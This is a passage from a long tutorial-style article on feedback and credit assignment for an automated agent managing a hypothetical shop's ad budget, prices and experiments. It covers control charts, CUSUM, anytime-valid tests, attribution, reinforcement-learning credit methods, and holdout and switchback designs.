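A gain of q = 1 raises the variance to 2σ² and the standard deviation of the shop's sales from 7 to 10. A gain of 0.5 adds a third to the variance, and a gain of 0.1 adds 5%. At q = 1, the budget also varies around a mean of $1,000 with a standard deviation of about $140. If each extra dollar of advertising brings in a little less than the one before, the shop sells less with this varying budget than with a steady one of the same average.

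Deming's two other rules do more damage. Under one, the agent adds each correction to the standard $1,000 instead of to the current budget. After 44 sales it spends $1,120 and expects 56. If it gets exactly 56, it sees six too many and spends $880, although going back to $1,000 would have been right. Sales jump from one side of the target to the other, and each day's luck adds to the jumps, so they grow. Georgantzas and Orsini give price wars between stores as an example. Under the other rule, the agent makes yesterday's result today's target. One poor day then lowers the goal, and nothing in the rule restores it. The Deming Institute lists changing a quota to match current output as a common version of this.

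### When the process drifts

Deming's result holds for a process whose average stays constant. MacGregor (1990), in *A Different View of the Funnel Experiment*, replied that such processes are uncommon in industries that produce continuously, where engineers had used active control with excellent results for decades. The statisticians George Box and Alberto Luceño later argued more broadly that processes people build drift away from target if left alone, that the inputs behind the drift are themselves drifting, and that removing the causes is often impossible or too expensive. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* (2013) summarizes their argument. The shop can't control its competitors or how quickly customers tire of an ad, so its average could easily drift too.

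One model covers both situations. Each day's count is an underlying level plus noise, and the level takes a small random step from one day to the next. Koopman (2016), in *Local Level Model*, presents the standard way to track such a level. The agent keeps an estimate and updates it with each new count:

new estimate = old estimate + K × (today's count − old estimate)

The weight K should be high when the agent's estimate is poor and low when the count is noisy. Let P be the variance of the error in the estimate before today's count arrives, measured in units of the noise variance. The best weight is K = P / (P + 1). Using the count reduces the error variance to K, and the next random step increases it by r, the drift variance divided by the noise variance. Once the process settles, P = K + r. Substituting this into the formula for K gives K² + rK = r, and so

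K = (−r + √(r² + 4r)) / 2

If the level never moves, r is 0 and so is K. Once the agent knows the level, it should ignore each new day's count, as Deming advised. If the level moves a lot compared with the noise, K approaches 1, and the latest count is nearly all that matters. With r = 0.01, K is about 0.095. For the shop, that r would mean average sales move by about 0.7 a day, under noise of 7. QuantEcon's *Reverse Engineering a la Muth* gives K = 0.181 for r = 0.04.

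This updating rule is exponential smoothing, in which a day's weight shrinks by the same percentage with each day that passes. At K = 0.095, the last seven days carry about half the total weight. In 1960, the economist John Muth asked what kind of process would make this rule the best forecast and arrived at this model of drift plus noise.

If a new budget takes full effect the next day, the best K is also the best gain. An agent that always offsets the drift it estimates expects to hit the target exactly, so any gap is its forecast error, and it should correct a share K of that error. The table shows how much the daily variance at other gains exceeds the variance from noise alone.

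| Gain | Stable process | Drifting process, r = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (no correction) | 1.00 | grows without limit |
| 0.05 | 1.03 | 1.13 |
| 0.095 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
| 0.2 | 1.11 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 1.33 | 1.35 |
| 1 | 2.00 | 2.01 |

Deming and MacGregor were both right about the cases they had in mind. Judging by the table, a gain of about 0.1 is a reasonable choice when nobody knows whether the process is drifting. It adds very little error if the process is stable and prevents a large error if it is drifting.

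The exact gain matters little near the best value. *Process Management in a Non-Stationary World* reports a simulation of 1,000 values with much stronger drift, for which the best gain was 0.5. Its author saw little difference between gains of 0.5 and 0.2 when adjusting the last stretch of the series. By the formula behind the table, the variance should be 25% higher at 0.2 than at 0.5, and the standard deviation 12% higher.

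Estimating r is harder. Koopman shows that each day's change has a correlation of −1/(r + 2) with the previous day's change. This is −0.5 for pure noise and −0.498 for r = 0.01, a difference too small to detect in a year of daily figures. Drift is easier to detect in monthly averages. In the shop, chance would typically change the average by 1.8 sales from one month to the next, while a drift of r = 0.01 would change it by about 3.2.

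### Control charts and CUSUM

Smoothing suits a level that moves in small steps. If a broken link cuts the shop's sales on a Tuesday, an agent using a gain of 0.095 will spend more to compensate and make up only half the loss within a week. It would do better to find the broken link and fix it.

Walter Shewhart of Bell Telephone Laboratories sketched the first modern control chart for this purpose in 1924. He distinguished the variation that is always present in a process from variation with a particular cause worth finding. His chart plots each result between two limits, usually three standard deviations above and below the average. For the shop, the limits are about 29 and 71 sales. The agent investigates any day that falls outside the limits and otherwise leaves the process alone.

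If the noise follows a normal distribution, a result falls outside these limits by chance about once in 370 days. This average time between false alarms is called the false-alarm interval. Because each day is checked separately, the chart can be slow to reveal a lasting change. According to JMP, a maker of statistics software, a shift of one standard deviation, or seven sales a day in the shop, goes unnoticed for 44 days on average.

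A week of moderately poor days is much less likely than one, and the CUSUM chart (short for "cumulative sum") takes this into account by adding up the shortfalls. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. Suppose the shop's agent wants to catch a lasting fall of 20%, from 50 sales to 40. It keeps a running total of how far each day falls short of 45, the halfway point. Days with more than 45 sales reduce the total, but never below zero. The agent raises an alarm when the total reaches 27, a level that keeps false alarms rarer than one a year. After a real fall, the counts might look like this:

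| Day after the fall | Sales | Shortfall from 45 | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 38 | 7 | 11 |
| 3 | 44 | 1 | 12 |
| 4 | 36 | 9 | 21 |
| 5 | 40 | 5 | 26 |
| 6 | 42 | 3 | 29 (alarm) |

None of these days is close to Shewhart's lower limit of 29 sales. While the average is still 50, the total tends to fall by five a day, which soon cancels the effect of a couple of poor days.

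The halfway point makes sense because a count of 45 is about equally likely whether the average is 40 or 50, so it is evidence for neither. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, notes that among all charts with the same false-alarm interval, this choice makes CUSUM the fastest for the shift it targets, though not for other shifts. A small allowance suits small changes and reacts slowly to big ones, and a large allowance does the opposite. With JMP's default settings, which target a shift of one standard deviation, CUSUM finds that shift in 10.4 days, compared with 44 for Shewhart's chart, and has fewer false alarms, one every 465 days. Shewhart's chart finds a shift of three standard deviations faster, in 2.0 days against 2.6.

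#### Charts for a process that the agent keeps adjusting

These charts assume that each day's random variation is independent of the day before, but an agent that reacts to every result makes later results depend on earlier ones. Singer and Ben-Gal (2007), in *The Funnel Experiment*, simulated a process with a rule that corrected each result by the average of the last two errors. They then tried charts that first fit a time-series model to remove this dependence. The charts should have flagged 5% of the groups of normal results, but they flagged 40% to 68%. CUSUM raised no alarm even after the process had changed, but it had little chance of detecting the change, which affected the spread of the results and not their average.

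The shop's agent can remove the effect of its own corrections before it judges a day. If sales rise and fall with the budget, it can chart sales per $1,000 spent, so a day with 45 sales on $900 counts as normal.

### How quickly an alarm can come

An alarm with a lower threshold detects real changes sooner but also goes off more often when nothing has changed. The best possible tradeoff depends on how much information each day's count gives about whether a change has happened.

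After a fall to 40 sales a day, a count of 36 is about seven times as likely as it would be if the average were still 50. A count of 44 is only 1.2 times as likely. Statisticians measure this evidence by the logarithm of the ratio, so that they can add up the days. A count of 36 is worth 1.97 and a count of 44 is worth 0.18, while a count of 50 is worth −1.16, since it speaks for no change. The average evidence per day after the fall is the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the new pattern and the old one. For Poisson counts it is

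new average × ln(new average / old average) + old average − new average

For a fall from 50 to 40, this comes to 1.07 a day.

Detection delay is the time between a real change and the alarm, once the data are available. For a long false-alarm interval, no rule can make the average delay much shorter than

ln(false-alarm interval) / information per day

The numerator is the amount of evidence the agent needs. If it accepts one false alarm a year on average, it needs evidence of about 365 to 1, and ln(365) is 5.9. Evidence accumulates at 1.07 a day, so this takes 5.5 days.

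| Lasting fall | New average | Information per day | Days to detect | Cost of the missing sales by then, at $20 each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 45 | 0.26 | 23 | $2,300 |
| 20% | 40 | 1.07 | 5.5 | $1,100 |
| 30% | 35 | 2.52 | 2.3 | $700 |

A fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect. A 10% fall loses the shop only a third as many sales each day as a 30% fall, but it costs more in total before the alarm. For small enough falls, waiting for proof costs more than checking the ads without it.

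These figures are large-sample approximations. *Asymptotically optimal sequential change detection for bounded means* (Ram and Ramdas, 2026) proves the limit for a false-alarm interval that grows without bound, and a year is too short for it to be precise. JMP's CUSUM detects a shift of 0.75 standard deviations in 17 days, where the formula gives 22. If we treat the shop's counts as normally distributed and tune a CUSUM to each fall, the delays are about 14, 5 and 2.5 days. The formula overestimates the delay for the smallest fall and is close for the other two. If sales take a week to reach the records, each delay is a week longer.

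Making false alarms much rarer delays detection only slightly, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the average time between false alarms. Going from one false alarm a year to one in ten years adds about two days to the detection of a 20% fall in sales. This helps an agent that watches many figures. If it watches 20 independent figures and allows one false alarm a year on each, it gets a false alarm about every 18 days. To get back to one a year overall, it has to allow each figure only one in 20 years, and it then takes about 8 days instead of 5.5 to detect a 20% fall in sales.

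### Looking at the same test every day

An agent may also compare two options, such as an old ad and a new one, and check each evening whether the difference has become statistically significant. If it fixes the amount of data in advance and tests once, an ordinary test at the 5% level will find a significant difference between two equally good ads 5% of the time. If it tests after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first significant result, the error rate is about 19%. If it keeps collecting data and testing indefinitely, it will eventually find a significant difference even when the ads are equally good.

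*Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) uses simulated surveys to demonstrate the problem. Respondents chose between two profiles at random, so any effect the simulation found was a false positive. It tested for an effect after every 10 respondents, from the 100th to the 2,500th. Ordinary p-values led to far too many false positives, but a method designed for continuous monitoring kept the rate below 5%.

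Such methods replace the confidence interval with a confidence sequence. A 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, and the chance that all of them contain the true value is at least 95%, as *Anytime-Valid Inference in Adaptive Experiments* (2025) explains. The agent can therefore check the results and stop at any time.

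One way to build these methods is to treat evidence as winnings from a bet. The shop's agent starts with $1 of play money and bets that the average has fallen from 50 to 40. Every evening it multiplies its money by how much more likely the day's count is at an average of 40 than at 50. A count of 36 multiplies the money by seven, and a count of 50 multiplies it by 0.31. If the average is still 50, the expected amount stays at $1 however long the agent plays. By Ville's inequality, the chance that the money ever reaches $20 is then at most 1 in 20. With the counts in the CUSUM table, the agent would have $92 after the fourth day, so it could reject an average of 50 at the 5% level.

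To detect a change, an e-detector starts a new bet every day and adds up the money from all of them. A single bet that began a year before the fall would have lost almost all its money on normal days, and no realistic run of bad days could win it back. CUSUM's reset to zero has a similar effect.

E-detectors also fix a weakness of the false-alarm interval, which is only an average. A rule with a 50% chance of a false alarm on the first day, and otherwise none for two years, also averages about a year, but nobody would want to use it. Ramdas (2026), in *Universality of e-detectors for ARL control*, shows that an e-detector set to an interval of b days has at most a t/b chance of a false alarm within the first t days. For an interval of a year, that is no more than 2% in the first week.

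Intervals that stay valid however often an agent checks its results have to be wider than those for a single test. *Confidence Horizons* (Mathis and Waudby-Smith, 2026) offers narrower intervals for an agent that knows it will stop by a certain date, but they carry no guarantee after that date. *AdapBench* (2026), a system for detecting changes in software speed, reports a change only when the whole interval lies outside a 3% band. An agent could use the same rule to ignore falls too small to be worth acting on.

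Late results complicate this kind of monitoring because a customer who saw the ad on Monday may buy after one who saw it on Wednesday. *Design-Based Anytime-Valid Inference for Randomized Experiments with Delayed Outcomes and Staggered Entry* (2026) therefore ties its confidence sequences to calendar time rather than the number of customers. When effects change over time, it recommends using these sequences to report what is known so far, rather than to stop early and declare a winner.

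### When the agent isn't sure what normal is

So far the agent has known that a normal day brings 50 sales. But sales at many shops also follow a weekly cycle. Suppose ours averages 45 sales from Monday to Thursday, 50 on Friday, 65 on Saturday and 55 on Sunday, which is still 50 overall. Compared with the overall average, a Saturday with 52 sales looks fine even though it is 20% below a normal Saturday, and an ordinary Monday looks 10% down.

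The agent should compare each day with the normal figure for that weekday. In Koopman's framework, this means adding seven weekday effects that sum to zero and letting them change slowly. These effects take time to learn, because after four weeks the agent has seen only four Saturdays, and their average has a standard error of about four sales. Weekly totals don't need weekday effects, since every week contains one of each day, but the agent then has to wait up to a week for the next total.

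Song (2026), in *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data*, makes the same point about a study of 96 people whose phones recorded who was near whom for 232 days. The analysis found that the network changed in the week of final exams. How surprising that change is depends on how much the network normally varies from day to day, including any weekly pattern.

The agent also has to know how noisy a normal day is. If the standard deviation of the shop's sales is 10 instead of the assumed 7, the CUSUM expected to raise less than one false alarm a year will raise about one every three months.

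Ram and Ramdas work out how much longer detection takes when the agent doesn't know the normal average. When several patterns count as normal, the agent has to rule out every one of them, so the delay depends on the one most similar to the new pattern. Suppose the shop's normal average could be anything from 47 to 50. The agent then has to distinguish a fall to 40 from an average of 47, and the information per day drops from 1.07 to 0.55. With one false alarm a year, detection takes about 11 days instead of 5.5. For results that lie within a known range, Ram and Ramdas also construct a rule that achieves their limit.

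The size of the fall is usually unknown too. *Adaptive Sequential Change Detection using Mixtures of Predictive Distributions*, another 2026 paper, describes why it is hard to estimate as the data come in. An estimate that uses many past days still includes some from before the change, which bias it, while one that uses only the last few days is mostly noise.

A newly installed agent may have neither the old average nor the new one to work from. Saha and Ramdas (2026), in *Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection*, show that it can still detect a change with the usual delay, but only if the normal period before the change was long enough. It could not detect a change on the first day, because it would have nothing to compare the new data with. *Optimal distribution-free sequential change detection with conformal martingales* (2026) finds that when the normal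 period is short, data from after the change eventually far outnumber the normal data, and the whole record looks like one unchanging process. If the shop's ads break three days after the agent starts, the agent may miss the problem entirely if it doesn't detect it soon.

Something similar happens to an experienced agent that keeps updating its estimate of normal sales. Suppose it uses exponential smoothing with K = 0.095 to forecast each day's sales, and runs the CUSUM on its forecast errors with the same allowance of five sales a day. After a 20% fall, the first day's sales are 10 below the forecast on average. As the forecast adapts, the average gap shrinks to about 9 the next day and to less than 5 by the eighth day, when it stops adding to the total. Unless random variation pushes it higher, the total peaks at about 18, below the alarm threshold of 27. To catch the fall, the agent also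 has to compare recent sales with an older average that it doesn't update every day.

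## Working out which action caused a late result

Suppose the shop's agent also sets the prices and writes the ads, and the platform records every sale immediately. On a Monday, the agent raises prices by 10%. Discount codes that the shop has already sent out let customers pay the old prices until Sunday night, so sales stay at 50 a day for the first week. The next Monday, the agent happens to introduce a new ad. Sales drop to 42 a day and stay there.

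The higher price reduces the shop's sales by ten a day, and the new ad adds two. But the agent sees sales fall from 50 a day to 42 after it changes the ad, so it attributes the drop to the ad and restores the old one. Sales then settle at 40 because the higher price is still in place.

No sales were missing from the records here, so waiting for complete data wouldn't have helped. A CUSUM chart would have detected the fall within about a week and shown roughly when sales fell, but not why. The agent attributed the fall to its latest change, which is a sensible rule only when actions take effect immediately.

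### When every day brings a change

An agent that acts daily constantly faces this problem. Suppose it makes one lasting change a day for 30 days, to a price, an ad or a delivery charge. If each change takes full effect at once, the 30 daily sales counts depend on 30 unknown effects. The agent can estimate each effect by subtracting the previous day's sales from that day's. However, each count has a standard deviation of about 7, so the difference between two counts has a standard deviation of about 10, and a change that adds five sales a day is hard to tell from one that loses five. If the agent had made a single change in the middle of the month, it could have compared average daily sales in the 15 days before and the 15 days after, and the standard error of the difference would have been about 2.6.

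Delay makes the problem unsolvable without further assumptions. If a change can affect sales on the same day and on each of the next seven, a drop on day 15 could come from any of the eight changes made since day 8. The 30 counts then depend on more than 200 unknown effects, and countless combinations of those effects fit the counts perfectly.

More data doesn't always help. If the agent always changes the budget and the price together, even years of records can't separate their effects.

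### Attribution rules

Advertising platforms assign credit for a sale by convention. Under the last-click rule, if someone clicks one ad on Monday and another on Wednesday, then buys within the attribution window, Wednesday's ad gets all the credit. The rule is easy to apply and never counts a sale twice, but it doesn't account for what the customer would have done without the ads.

The causal effect of an ad is the expected number of sales with it minus the expected number without it. *Incrementality Bidding and Attribution* (2022) therefore distinguishes the cost per action, which counts every sale, from the cost per incremental action, which counts only the sales the ads caused.

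Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer (2023), in *Predicted Incrementality by Experimentation (PIE) for Ad Measurement*, measured the difference using 2,226 results from experiments at Meta. Each experiment hid an advertiser's campaign from a random group of users. The outcomes included purchases, additions to a shopping cart and page views. Last-click attribution with a seven-day window overstated the campaigns' effect per dollar by a factor of 1.33 on average. The factor was 1.2 in e-commerce and 2.0 in travel, where about half of the credited outcomes would have happened anyway. If the shop's records overstate its results by the average factor, the ads cause about 38 of the 50 daily sales, and an extra sale costs $26 instead of $20.

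The last-click figures still ranked campaigns well (their rank correlation with the experimental results was 0.89), so they are more useful for choosing between two campaigns than for deciding whether either is worth its cost. If an advertiser keeps a purchase campaign only when it does better than the typical one, last-click figures would lead to a different decision from the experiment about 19% of the time. In most of these cases, the advertiser would keep a campaign it should have dropped. Gordon and colleagues warn that the bias may be different for search ads, because people who search for a product often already intend to buy it.

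Even with better statistics, it is hard to work out an ad's effect from the records of an ordinary campaign. Facebook shows ads to the people it predicts are likely to respond, and people who spend more time online both see more ads and buy more. Comparing users who saw an ad with users who didn't therefore partly compares likely buyers with unlikely ones. In *A Comparison of Approaches to Advertising Measurement* (Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues, 2018), methods that adjust for such differences were wrong by a factor of three in half of the 15 campaigns studied. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) repeated the test on 663 experiments, with more than 5,000 facts about each user. The median campaign raised purchases by 5%, but the two adjustment methods it tested gave median estimates of 24% and 64%.

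Attribution data are much more useful when calibrated with experiments. The 2023 study trained a model to predict a campaign's true effect from its last-click count and other features. The model's predictions explained 88% of the variation in effects between campaigns, while raw last-click counts explained 19%. The model needed many experiments to do this, and when trained on only 50 it explained 37%. A shop could use a simpler method that is common in the industry. It would run one experiment, work out what share of the credited sales the campaign caused, and multiply later counts by that share until conditions change.

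### How reinforcement learning assigns credit

In reinforcement learning, a program learns a policy by trying actions and receiving rewards. Researchers have worked on late rewards for decades. Their methods usually divide experience into episodes, such as one game or one month of trading, and add up the rewards in each episode to get its return. The program also estimates the value of a situation, which is the total reward it can expect from that point on.

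A small version of the price example shows how the methods differ. The agent raises the price on Monday, sales stay normal through Wednesday, and on Thursday the shop sells ten fewer than usual. The rewards for the four days are 0, 0, 0 and −10. The agent goes through these four days repeatedly to learn the value of each day, which is −10 for all four. It starts with estimates of zero and corrects half of the error at each update.

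The simplest method waits until Thursday night and moves every estimate toward the total reward that followed. After one pass, all four estimates are −5, and after four passes they are −9.4.

Temporal-difference learning doesn't wait for the end. Each day, it moves that day's estimate toward the day's reward plus the current estimate for tomorrow:

new V(today) = V(today) + ½ × [reward today + V(tomorrow) − V(today)]

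| Estimates after | Monday | Tuesday | Wednesday | Thursday |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pass 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −5 |
| Pass 2 | 0 | 0 | −2.5 | −7.5 |
| Pass 3 | 0 | −1.25 | −5 | −8.75 |
| Pass 4 | −0.6 | −3.1 | −6.9 | −9.4 |

Each pass carries the loss back to the estimate for one day earlier. After three passes, Monday's estimate still shows no harm from the price increase. If a full week separated the increase from the loss, Monday's estimate would first change on the eighth pass, and only by 0.04 sales. *RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) proves that the number of updates this method needs can grow exponentially with the delay.

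Whole-episode returns look better here only because the example has no noise. They are unbiased, but they include the random variation from every day in the episode. Over a month, the shop's total sales have a standard deviation of 39. To estimate the effect of an action that loses ten sales, with a standard error of five, the agent would need 120 months with the action and 120 without. Temporal-difference learning replaces the later days' random results with an estimate built from many earlier passes. Its updates are much less noisy, but they are biased while that estimate is wrong.

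With eligibility traces, each new error updates the estimates for all past situations. The agent keeps a trace for each situation, multiplies it by a factor λ at every step, and changes each estimate in proportion to its trace. With λ = 0.8, the first Thursday changes the four estimates by −2.6, −3.2, −4 and −5. Setting λ to 0 gives the results in the table above and setting it to 1 gives whole-episode returns, so values in between are a compromise. Language-model training often uses a similar method called generalized advantage estimation. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents on long tasks, lists a 2026 paper by Mou and colleagues on "selective eligibility traces" for training language models.

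A trace fades with time, regardless of which action caused the reward. In the opening case, the price increase came seven days before sales fell, so with λ = 0.8 it would get only 21% as much blame as the new ad. Many repetitions in which the ad and the price varied separately would correct this, but the shop has had only one.

#### Moving the reward to the action

RUDDER, a method by Arjona-Medina and colleagues, assigns the delayed reward to the steps that made it predictable. It trains a model on completed episodes to predict the final return from the events so far, then credits each action with the change in that prediction when the action happens.

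Suppose the agent has records of many four-day episodes, half of them with a price increase. On Monday morning the model predicts −5, the average. If the agent raises the price, the prediction drops to −10 and stays there, so Monday's action gets −5 and the actions on other days get 0. If the agent leaves the price alone, the prediction rises to 0 and Monday's action gets +5. The two credits differ by ten sales, the full effect of the price increase, so the agent can learn that effect from Monday's credit alone.

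This redistribution doesn't change which policy is best, even if the prediction model is poor, but a good model makes learning faster. On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods that use whole-episode returns and exponentially faster than methods that use eligibility traces. It also improved scores on Atari games, most clearly in those with delayed rewards. *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023) describes several successors. One uses no such predictions and gives every step an equal share, which would be −2.5 for each day with a price increase.

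RUDDER still depends on records in which actions vary separately. If every past price increase had come with a new ad, the prediction model could attribute the loss to either the increase or the ad.

### Credit for language-model agents

Researchers now face the same problem when they train language models to carry out long tasks. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) surveys 69 papers on it from January 2024 to July 2026. Much of this work tries to improve on GRPO, a training method that runs a task several times and scores each run by comparing its final result with the group's average. GRPO then applies that score to everything the model wrote during the run. In one software-engineering setup, a run averaged about 64 turns. If the agent makes one disastrous tool call on the third turn of such a run, dozens of good decisions get the same penalty.

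One way to identify the action responsible is to compare what happened after different actions in the same state. GiGPO, the method in *Group-in-Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2025), does this for states that recur across runs. It beat GRPO by more than 12% on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and by more than 9% on WebShop, a simulated online store.

*Matched-Context Group Policy Optimization for LLM Agent Training* (2026) points out that states that look the same can differ in ways that matter. The shop's dashboard might show 50 sales and a $1,000 budget on two mornings, but on one of them a price increase from last week is about to affect sales. If the agent compares the actions it took on those mornings, it will attribute the effect of the price increase to one of those actions.

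Assigning credit in finer detail makes the estimates noisier. *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) therefore combines a score for the whole run with a score for each step, and varies the balance between them from one decision to the next.

In *From Outcomes to Steps*, Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026) measured how well a standard value model assigns credit. They started from the same point in a task, tried different actions, and completed the task several times after each one to see which was better. The value model ranked pairs of actions less accurately the further they were from the end of the task, and for the most distant decisions it did little better than chance. This is a problem for any agent whose important decisions come long before their results.

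The paper's own method, SCALE, adds a second prediction, the probability that the task will eventually succeed. An action earns credit if it raises this probability and loses credit if it lowers it, as in RUDDER. SCALE also checks these predictions against actual outcomes and ignores them if they are no better than always predicting the average success rate. In most settings, SCALE beat the training methods it was compared with, by up to 4.1 percentage points.

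These methods learn from many runs of tasks that researchers can restart, but a shop cannot repeat a month, and its customers remember the last price.

Zhang also argues that a credit score is only a prediction unless someone tests whether the action caused the result. The cleanest test is to restore the exact situation before the action, try an alternative, and continue in the same way in both cases, which simulators can allow. Without such a test, it can be impossible to tell from records even whether an action helped or hurt. Suppose the shop's agent runs a special ad only on rainy days, the records don't include the weather, and sales are 50 every day. The ad might raise sales by ten while rain lowers them by ten, or the reverse. Both explanations fit the records equally well, and more of the same records wouldn't show which is right.

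### Rewards that arrive summed and unlabelled

Platform records at least connect each sale to a click. A shop that advertises on posters sees only each day's total sales, which mix the effects of several days' advertising.

Pike-Burke, Agrawal and colleagues (2017), in *Bandits with Delayed, Aggregated Anonymous Feedback*, studied a bandit problem, in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown average rewards and learns only about the options it tries. In their version, each reward arrives after a random delay, and the agent sees only the sum of the rewards that arrive in each round. They call working out which action earned which reward "hopeless" for a passive learner without further information. An agent that controls the timing of its actions can solve the problem by sticking with each option for a long time.

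The shop example shows why this works. Suppose each day of poster A eventually brings 50 sales and each day of poster B brings 40, with the same delays as the shop's clicks. If the agent alternates the posters daily, it sees about 46 sales on A days and 44 on B days, a difference of two instead of ten, because much of each day's total comes from the other poster. If it alternates them in 14-day stretches, it sees averages of 48.7 and 41.3. If it also discards the first seven days of each stretch, it sees the true 50 and 40.

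In each phase, the algorithm of Pike-Burke and colleagues plays every remaining option for a long stretch, then drops those clearly worse than the best. The margin for dropping an option halves each phase, so the algorithm collects more data to support the finer comparison. In the versions for bounded or well-behaved delays, it also discards the results of a "bridge period" between phases to keep late rewards from distorting the next comparison.

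They measure its performance by regret, the total reward lost by not always choosing the best option. With K options and T rounds, and delays that have a known average and a known, not too large maximum, the worst-case regret grows no faster than

√(K × T × log K) + K × average delay

The delay reduces the agent's total reward by an amount that doesn't grow with time, so in the long run the agent does almost as well as if every reward were labeled with its action. This is a surprisingly good result, but the simulations lasted 250,000 rounds, or 685 years of daily decisions. The model also assumes that each reward depends only on the action that produced it, so it doesn't cover a price increase that drives customers away and reduces the rewards of later actions.

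### Holdout groups

An agent can test directly whether an action caused a result by running an experiment, such as a holdout test. A random group of people doesn't get the treatment, and the agent compares their purchases with everyone else's over the same days. A price change, a holiday or an expired discount code affects both groups alike, so it can't explain the difference between them.

Gordon, Zettelmeyer and colleagues describe how Facebook measures the effect of an ad campaign. It randomly assigns each user in the target audience to a test or control group. When the advertiser's ad wins the auction for a space on a control user's screen, Facebook shows the runner-up's ad instead. Control users therefore see what they would have seen if the campaign had never run.

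A holdout would have kept the agent from dropping the new ad in the opening case. The agent would have shown the new ad to a random half of the audience and kept the old ad for the rest. When the codes expired, sales would have fallen in both halves, suggesting that the ad was not the cause. If the new ad had caused the whole drop from 50 to 42, the halves would have differed by four sales a day, and this difference would have exceeded twice its standard error after about 12 days. Confirming the ad's actual effect, a gain of two sales a day, would have taken more than five months.

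To measure the total effect of advertising, the agent has to show some people no ads. Suppose the ads cause 38 of the shop's 50 daily sales, and the shop shows no ads to 10% of its audience for four weeks. The agent would estimate that the ads cause 38 sales a day, with a standard error of 2.5. The shop would lose about 106 sales over the four weeks but save the money for those ads.

This test is quick because the invented ads are very effective. If they raised sales by only 5%, the median increase in purchases in the Facebook experiments, a 10% holdout would need about a year for the effect to reach twice its standard error. Holding out half the audience would shorten this to about four and a half months. Large advertisers can run shorter tests because they reach more people. In the Meta data, the median experiment lasted 28 days, held out 10% of users and included 7.4 million people.

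### Switchback experiments

A shop can't easily run a holdout test on something that affects everyone, such as a price on a shelf sign. Instead, it can alternate between the old and new prices and compare the periods. This is a switchback, which Hu and Wager (2022) describe in *Switchback Experiments under Geometric Mixing* as repeatedly turning an intervention on and off for a whole system.

The main danger is carry-over, when one period's treatment still affects results in the next. According to *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation* (2025), the statistician William Cochran first discussed this risk formally in 1939. As with the posters, the solution is to make each block longer than the carry-over and leave its first part, the "burn-in", out of the analysis. If a price takes a week to take full effect, the shop could use two-week blocks and analyze only the second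 week of each, which also includes each day of the week once. The agent should choose the order of the prices at random so that it doesn't coincide with another cycle, such as paydays.

Skipping the burn-in increases the error by a larger factor in longer experiments. Hu and Wager show that when carry-over fades at a steady rate, the error of a standard switchback shrinks with the cube root of the experiment's length, so halving the error requires an experiment eight times as long. With well-chosen burn-in periods, the error shrinks almost with the square root of the length, so halving it requires an experiment a little more than four times as long.

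*Randomization Tests in Switchback Experiments* (2026) emphasizes that a switchback produces many observations but few independent assignments. Suppose the shop tests its price increase for eight weeks, choosing two of four blocks at random for the higher price. That gives 56 days of sales but only six possible schedules. A randomization test counts how many of those schedules would have produced a difference at least as large as the real one if the price had no effect. Even if the real schedule gives the largest difference, this would happen by chance one time in six. Six blocks, three at each price, allow 20 schedules and can bring the probability down to 5%, but they take 12 weeks. The shop charges the worse price for six of those weeks and loses about 420 sales as a result.

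The agent may be able to get more assignments from the same number of weeks. A shop with many products could switch each product's price on its own random schedule, which is the idea behind *Robust and efficient multiple-unit switchback experimentation*. This works best if changing one product's price doesn't affect sales of the others.

The right block length depends on how long the carry-over lasts, which the agent usually doesn't know. *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments* (2020) proposes a series of experiments to find out. The carry-over may also have no clear end, as in some of the models in *Data-Driven Switchback Experiments* (2024), where it fades gradually. Customers might also notice the pattern and wait for the cheaper weeks, so a future price affects sales today. *Unraveling the Interplay between Carryover Effects and Reward Autocorrelations in Switchback Experiments*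 (2024) advises caution when carry-over is large, switching is expensive or the system changes quickly.

Each price test takes six two-week blocks, so the shop has time for about four a year. It can run holdout tests on its ads during the same weeks, since both halves of the audience face the same price on any given day. Most of the agent's daily changes will never be tested individually, so it makes sense to save the experiments for decisions that would be expensive to get wrong, and to change fewer things between tests.

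## Reinforcement learning when feedback arrives late

Suppose each result is now labeled with the action that caused it, so the agent no longer has to work out which action to credit. It still has to act on old information. When the shop's agent sets a budget on Tuesday morning, the latest complete record is from Monday of the previous week, and the seven budgets it has set since then have already changed the situation.

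Standard reinforcement-learning methods assume that the agent sees the current situation before it acts. Nath, Baranwal and Khadilkar (2021) report that delays often prevent these methods from learning anything substantial.

### Late observations, late execution and late rewards

The state is everything about the present situation that matters for what happens next. *Markov decision processes with delays and asynchronous cost collection* (Katsikopoulos and Engelbrecht, 2003) distinguishes three delays. The agent may observe the state late, as when it learns how customers feel about the ads from a weekly report. Its action may be executed late, as when the platform applies a new budget a week after the agent enters it. The reward (in the paper's terms, the cost) may also arrive late, as when the shop receives a commission a month after the sale.

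Late observation and late execution lead to the same decision problem. Suppose the agent sees today's state, but the platform applies each new budget after seven days. The seven budgets already in the queue will run first, so the agent has to choose a budget for a state seven budgets beyond the one it sees. It would face the same task if budgets took effect at once and its observations were seven days old, or if one delay were three days and the other four. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning via Conservative Agent for Environments with Random Delays*, also include the time the agent takes to choose an action, and note that only the total delay matters for the decision.

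A delayed reward is less of a problem for an agent that sees the state on time and already knows the reward for each action. It can plan as usual, as long as it discounts delayed rewards correctly. Delay is harder for an agent that is still learning, because it must keep choosing actions before it knows the results of earlier ones.

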